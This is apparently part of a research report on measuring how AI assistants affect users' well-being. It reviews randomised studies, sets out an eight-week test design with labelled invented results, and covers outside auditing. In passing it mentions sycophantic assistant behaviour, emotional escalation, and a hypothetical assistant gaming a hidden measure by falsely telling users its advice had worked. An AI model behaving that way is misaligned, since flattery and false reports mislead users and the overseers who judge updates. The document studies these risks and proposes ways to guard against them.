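The fall in social satisfaction is the most worrying of these results, but it needs replicating. The researchers planned to examine that outcome but labelled it exploratory. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, so the effect may be smaller across the full range of things people discuss. The study compared the sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, so it doesn't show that the sycophantic one left people less satisfied than they would have been without any AI.

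### Well-being after days or weeks

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the first long experiments on assistants and well-being (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a way of talking to ChatGPT (typing, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's choice).

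By the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. An evaluator can conclude little from either change, because the study had no group without a chatbot and the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both.

The study's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use. They adjusted for loneliness at the start, but people who became lonelier during the month may have turned to ChatGPT more as a result.

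After the researchers adjusted for time spent, voice users ended up a little less lonely than people who typed. This comparison isn't purely experimental, because the voices made people talk for longer. Typists averaged 4.4 minutes a day, and people with the expressive voice averaged 6.2. At six minutes a day, the adjustment therefore compares typical users of the expressive voice with unusually keen typists.

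Kirk and colleagues' experiment gives a clearer answer on friendliness. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers created five versions of the AI by adding a fixed pattern of numbers, at different strengths, to the internal activity of Llama 3.1. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotion and talked as if it had a life of its own. The researchers also randomly assigned people to talk about either emotional matters or politics, and gave half of them an assistant that remembered earlier chats.

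*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), also from the UK AI Security Institute, reports how often people followed an AI's advice. In the study, 2,302 British adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen comparison group talked about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. More than 60% followed the advice even when it was risky or hard to reverse.

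Both studies combined several standard questionnaires into broad scores. Positive numbers mean better well-being. Kirk and colleagues' figures are in SD, and Luettgau and colleagues' are in points on a combined score:

| Study | Comparison | Measured | Effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly or cold assistant, emotional health | After four weeks | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) |
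| Kirk and colleagues | Friendly or cold assistant, social health | After four weeks | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) |
| Kirk and colleagues | Emotional or political topics, emotional health | After four weeks | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or hobbies | Straight afterwards | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Personal advice or hobbies | Two to three weeks later | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
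| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice with or without access to personal details | Two to three weeks later | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) |

The first result is precise enough to make it unlikely that a friendlier assistant improves emotional health even as much as quitting Facebook did in 2020 (0.06 SD). People felt better immediately after talking to the friendlier versions, but that advantage shrank over the month.

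People who discussed their feelings had poorer emotional health than those who discussed politics, but talking about feelings may have failed to help rather than done harm. The feelings group was about as well off as a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group did better than that separate group. People weren't randomly assigned to the separate group, so this comparison is only suggestive.

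The friendlier assistants made people more attached. Users felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100, and were more interested in AI companionship in future. For 23% of all participants, this sadness grew over the month while their enjoyment fell, a pattern Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a friendly assistant instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern. "Dependence" is a strong word for this, since the sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. But a moderately friendly assistant produced the most attachment, and typical commercial models of 2025 were already close to that level of friendliness.

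Kirk and colleagues ran a randomised comparison of different assistants, and Luettgau and colleagues ran one of different conversation topics, so neither study can show whether people are better off using an assistant than not using one. Talking to GPT-4o about hobbies lifted people's mood for a while, but talking to another person might have the same effect.

The evidence on personalisation is mixed. Giving GPT-4o access to people's details slightly improved their well-being, but in Kirk and colleagues' much longer study, an assistant with a memory had no detectable effect on it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the AI and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them, but personalisation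 did affect how much they disclosed and how they responded to advice.

In a pilot for that study, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions for every group. This was a responsible precaution, but it means they tested a more careful assistant than the original. Before anyone saw the messages, Luettgau and colleagues likewise filtered out the 0.09% that might have contained harmful advice.

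The average effect can also be small even when a few people are seriously harmed, so Luettgau and colleagues counted the participants who rose above the usual screening threshold for depression or anxiety. About 6% to 8% did so in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies. This is reassuring about a single filtered conversation in the general population, but it has little bearing on the lawsuits over users who died or lost touch with reality, because those involve vulnerable people who talked to an unfiltered assistant for months.

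## Checking a claim that an AI assistant update helped its users

Suppose a company announces that its AI assistant "now supports your long-term goals". After the update, the assistant remembers the goals users mention, gives hints instead of finished work to people who are trying to learn, and tells users when a plan conflicts with a goal. If a user who is saving for a flat asks about a car loan, the new version mentions the flat. The methods for testing feeds would work on a claim like this, with some changes.

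### The procedure

1. State the claim. For example, among adults who use the assistant every week, having the update for eight weeks instead of the old version makes people more likely to say, a month later, that its advice was good for them.
2. Check that the assistant's behaviour changed. Outsiders write 400 test conversations in which a user mentions a goal and later asks for something that conflicts with it. Raters who don't know which version wrote each reply find that the old one considered the goal in 20% of cases and the new one in 55%.
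3. Survey people before the test. Each person names a goal, a decision she expects to make in the next two months, a skill she wants to keep, and how much she wants to use the assistant.
4. Register the outcomes in advance. The company publishes the questions, the planned analysis and the results that would count against the update.
5. Assign accounts at random to the old or new version for eight weeks.
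6. Survey both groups in week 8 and again in week 12, including people who have stopped using the assistant.
7. Have an outside team analyse the data and publish the results without needing the company's permission.
8. If the company launches the update after week 8, keep the comparison group on the old version as a holdout group.

The update may rarely matter in real use. If one conversation in 20 involves a conflict with a goal, the update would change how the assistant handles about 2% of conversations (0.35 × 0.05), so an evaluator should expect a small average effect.

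The survey in step 3 is needed because an update may change who asks the assistant for advice. If the new version annoys people who want quick approval, they may stop confiding in it. A company that followed up only with people who had asked for advice would then be surveying a group that seems unusually satisfied. It is safer to have everyone name a decision before the test, ask everyone to discuss it with the assistant in the first week, and later compare how things turned out for all of them.

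Outside researchers have run an eight-week test, much longer than most tests before a launch, without a company's help. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot with web search, voice and a phone version. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to different conditions, and 2,566 (81%) completed the final survey. Participants could bring over what their usual assistant knew about them, and the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. A company could run a test this long more easily because its users already have the product.

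Companies can also randomly assign users to different versions of an assistant inside their own apps. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a test offered to 5,960 American adults on the Google Health App. The test compared a basic chatbot with two versions that guided people through preparing for a doctor's appointment. People who used the guided versions more often said they felt prepared. But they were surveyed immediately after the chat, so the results can't show whether the appointment went better.

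### Outcomes suited to an assistant

| Outcome | How the evaluator could measure it |
|---|---|
| Endorsement of the advice | In week 12: "Knowing what you know now, was the assistant's advice good for you?" |
| Results of the decision | Satisfaction with the decision named before the test, plus records such as savings where they exist |
| Skills | A short task without the assistant, in the skill the user wanted to keep |
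| Human contact | Days in the past week with a real conversation with a friend or relative |
| Wanted use | The gap between the hours of use in the logs and the hours the user said she wanted |

Approval of an adviser is a poor substitute for these measures. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI, another person or nobody. They judged the AI advisers more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but decisions didn't differ between the three groups.

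Some decisions, such as what to eat, can be recorded as people make them. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week trial of a nutrition chatbot in which people logged their meals every day and answered a weekly questionnaire about their mood. Researchers can therefore compare what people ate as well as what they thought of the advice. There is no similar log of whether leaving a job was wise, and a sensible decision can turn out badly through bad luck. In a large randomised test, though, luck should affect both groups about equally.

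Benefits can also fade. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot reduced distress after a breakup, but the advantage over the comparison group shrank between seven days and one month. At one month, distress had fallen by 9.8 points with the chatbot and 7.3 points without it. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) surveyed people again four weeks after the final interview, and the same delay would be reasonable for the invented test.

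People who use an assistant can lose a skill without it showing, because the work still gets done. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some people GPT-5 for a set of fraction problems, then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the comparison group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations.

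That estimate was probably too large. The researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass this screen by getting the answers from GPT-5. In a second experiment, they screened people before anyone had the AI, and the difference shrank to 0.20 SD (71% against 77%). An evaluator should therefore avoid dropping people for anything they do after the test begins.

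In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. This result is encouraging for an update that gives hints, but participants chose how to use the AI, so the company would still need to test the update itself.

Other studies show why the skills test has to be done without the assistant. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that people did worse on logic puzzles alone than their performance with AI help predicted. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), Strömberg and colleagues estimated that Chinese secondary students who adopted AI got higher homework scores but lower scores in closed-book exams. The same review cites Karny and colleagues, who found an immediate benefit from AI help and no later loss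 of skill, so an evaluator can't assume that every assistant weakens every skill.

Questions about human contact need careful wording. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial in which people said, before and after, whether they would take a personal problem to an AI and, separately, whether they would take it to a human. Separate questions are better because someone can start confiding in an assistant and still confide in friends. Akbulut and colleagues also asked whether people regretted what they had disclosed, which is useful to ask about any assistant with a memory.

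Wanted use should be scored by the gap between the hours a user wants to spend with the assistant and the hours she spends, whether she goes over or under. If she wants three hours a week and spends five, the gap is two hours. If she stops using the assistant, the gap is three hours. Counting hours under the wanted amount keeps the company from improving its score by driving away the people it serves badly.

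### How many people to invite

The formula from the like-count test, n = 15.7 ÷ d², gives 6,280 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. If 40% of people answer the survey, the company has to invite 6,280 ÷ 0.40, or 15,700 people per group. The number depends heavily on the response rate:

| Share who answer | People to invite in each group |
|---|---|
| 81%, as in Velez and colleagues' paid study | 7,700 |
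| 40% | 15,700 |
| 37%, as in a year-long study of Character.AI users | 16,900 |
| 16%, if only week-8 respondents get the week-12 survey and 40% of them answer | 39,300 |

The 37% comes from *Living with AI Companions* (2026), in which 439 of 1,182 people returned for a second survey after about a year. All 1,182 had already answered one survey, so the response rate among ordinary users could be lower. About a quarter of those who returned had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers kept them in the analysis. The company in the example should also keep people who stop using its assistant in the analysis, and should invite everyone to the week-12 survey, including those who didn't answer in week 8.

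The figure of 15,700 assumes one main outcome. If the company wanted to claim success when any of five outcomes improved, a strict correction for the extra chances of a false positive would raise the figure to about 23,400. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge planned to register predictions for its primary outcomes, correct for the number of tests, and treat secondary outcomes as exploratory.

### Reading the results

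The secondary outcomes also serve as checks for harm. A finding of "no significant harm" is weak evidence of safety, so the company should register the largest loss it would accept, say 0.05 SD, and require the confidence interval to exclude any larger loss. With 6,280 answers per group, the 95% interval extends 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate.

In these invented results, a positive number means that users with the new version did better:

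| Outcome | Effect in SD | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of the advice (main outcome) | +0.06 | +0.025 to +0.095 | Improved |
| Results of the decision | +0.02 | −0.015 to +0.055 | No unacceptable loss, but no clear gain |
| Skills | +0.01 | −0.025 to +0.045 | No unacceptable loss, but no clear gain |
| Human contact | −0.03 | −0.065 to +0.005 | An unacceptable loss is possible |
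| Wanted use | +0.04 | +0.005 to +0.075 | Probably improved |

The company could truthfully say that people were slightly more likely to stand by the assistant's advice a month later, but not that they made better decisions. It should find out more about human contact before calling the update good for users. If the main outcome had shown no gain, the improvement in wanted use would not have supported the claim, because the company had registered a different test of success.

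### Where assistants differ from feeds

Outsiders can use test accounts to see how an assistant responds to scripted prompts, but they can't see what it told a real user about her marriage. Users can donate their conversations, though they may leave out the most personal ones. The outside team could instead write software that classifies the conversations, and the company could run it on its own servers. The team would receive the counts, the survey answers and the group assignments, but not the text of the conversations.

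New test accounts are less realistic when an assistant remembers its users. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. Tests on a new account would miss such cases, so auditors should build up a history over several weeks before testing. People who switch back to the old version may keep memories that the new one collected, so the comparison group should consist of people who have never had the update.

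OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before it withdrew the sycophantic one, or about one every ten weeks, so an eight-week test would often overlap with another update. A company running such a test should give both groups any unrelated update on the same day and keep a log of these updates. A long holdout is harder to run because the company may have to train two versions of each new model, one with the goal-supporting behaviour and one without, so six months may be more realistic than a year.

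An assistant's help with work tasks is easier to evaluate than a feed, because an evaluator can check whether code passes its tests or a spreadsheet adds up without asking the user's opinion. Akbulut and colleagues built a similar check into a study of personal advice. After the last conversation, participants had to suggest unusual uses for a household object, and the researchers counted how often participants accepted impossible suggestions from the AI. But a correct answer may be the wrong kind of help for someone who wanted to learn how to find it.

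Outsiders have fewer ways to change an assistant than to change a feed, because a browser extension can't produce the reply an updated model would give. Researchers can build a chatbot on a company's model, as Velez and colleagues did, but their version won't have the same memory, instructions and features as the company's product.

Spillover should be a smaller problem for an AI assistant than for a recommender, because one user's conversations don't normally change another user's replies. The company can therefore randomise individual accounts instead of clusters of friends. But advice about a quarrel also affects the other person in it, and a survey of users won't reach that person.

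### Keeping some measures out of training

A measure of whether an update helped users may stop working once a company trains on it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The GPT-4o update showed how this can happen with thumbs-up ratings. If the company trained its assistant to raise endorsement in week 12, the assistant might learn to give better advice, but it might also learn to tell users that its earlier advice had worked, even when it hadn't.

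The remedy is to hide some measures from the people and software that train the model. The outside team could hold its own test conversations, survey questions and unaided tasks, and replace them regularly. The company would get only one overall result per update, which is too little to train on directly. If the measures used in training improved by 0.20 SD over a year while the hidden ones did not change, the model would probably have learned to score well without helping users more.

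Picking the best of many versions inflates the winner's result, even if nobody trains on the measure, just as picking the best of many survey questions does. Suppose the company tests 20 candidate updates that have no effect, each against its own comparison group, with 6,280 answers per group. The best one will appear to help by about 0.03 SD. The company should test the winner again on new people before announcing anything.

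The objection holds for any single measure that a company can see. It is weaker against several measures hidden from the company, particularly tests of what people can do without the assistant, because an assistant can't improve those results just by persuading users that it has helped.

### Who decides what is good for the user

A second objection is that evaluators impose their own idea of what is good for users. A researcher may think it is healthy for people to talk to friends and write their own letters. But a user with severe social anxiety may be relieved to discuss a problem with software first, and a busy parent may not mind forgetting how to write a cover letter.

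The survey before the test answers much of this objection by letting users set their own standards. If someone names no skill she wants to keep, the evaluator leaves her out of the skills test. This doesn't bias the comparison, because she answered before she was randomly assigned a version. Contact with friends can count as a benefit only for people who said they wanted to maintain or increase it.

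People's goals also change, and the assistant may be the cause. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* found that using an AI for emotional support shifted people's preferences even when they hadn't chosen to use it that way. If the evaluator uses only the goals people hold at the end, an assistant that talks them out of difficult goals will score well. If she uses only their original goals, someone who drops a bad plan after good advice will count as a failure. She should report both results and ask people whose goals changed whether they are glad of the change.

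Evaluators still have to choose which questions to ask and how much each answer matters, which is another reason to publish every result.

### What the new outside auditors will examine

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The deadline is part of implementing a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

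The accord's auditors will assess whether each company's internal controls work, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Those controls should monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks, and stop models from hacking into systems. Neither that article nor *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) mentions any duty to check how users fare.

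The commitments are also loose. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), and Duball found no announced way to enforce the accord (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

A company could still ask its auditor to cover user welfare. The word "alignment" is broad enough to include sycophancy, and the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place. A company could add a rule requiring a randomised test to support any claim that an update is good for users. The auditor would then check that the company ran the test and published every outcome it had registered.
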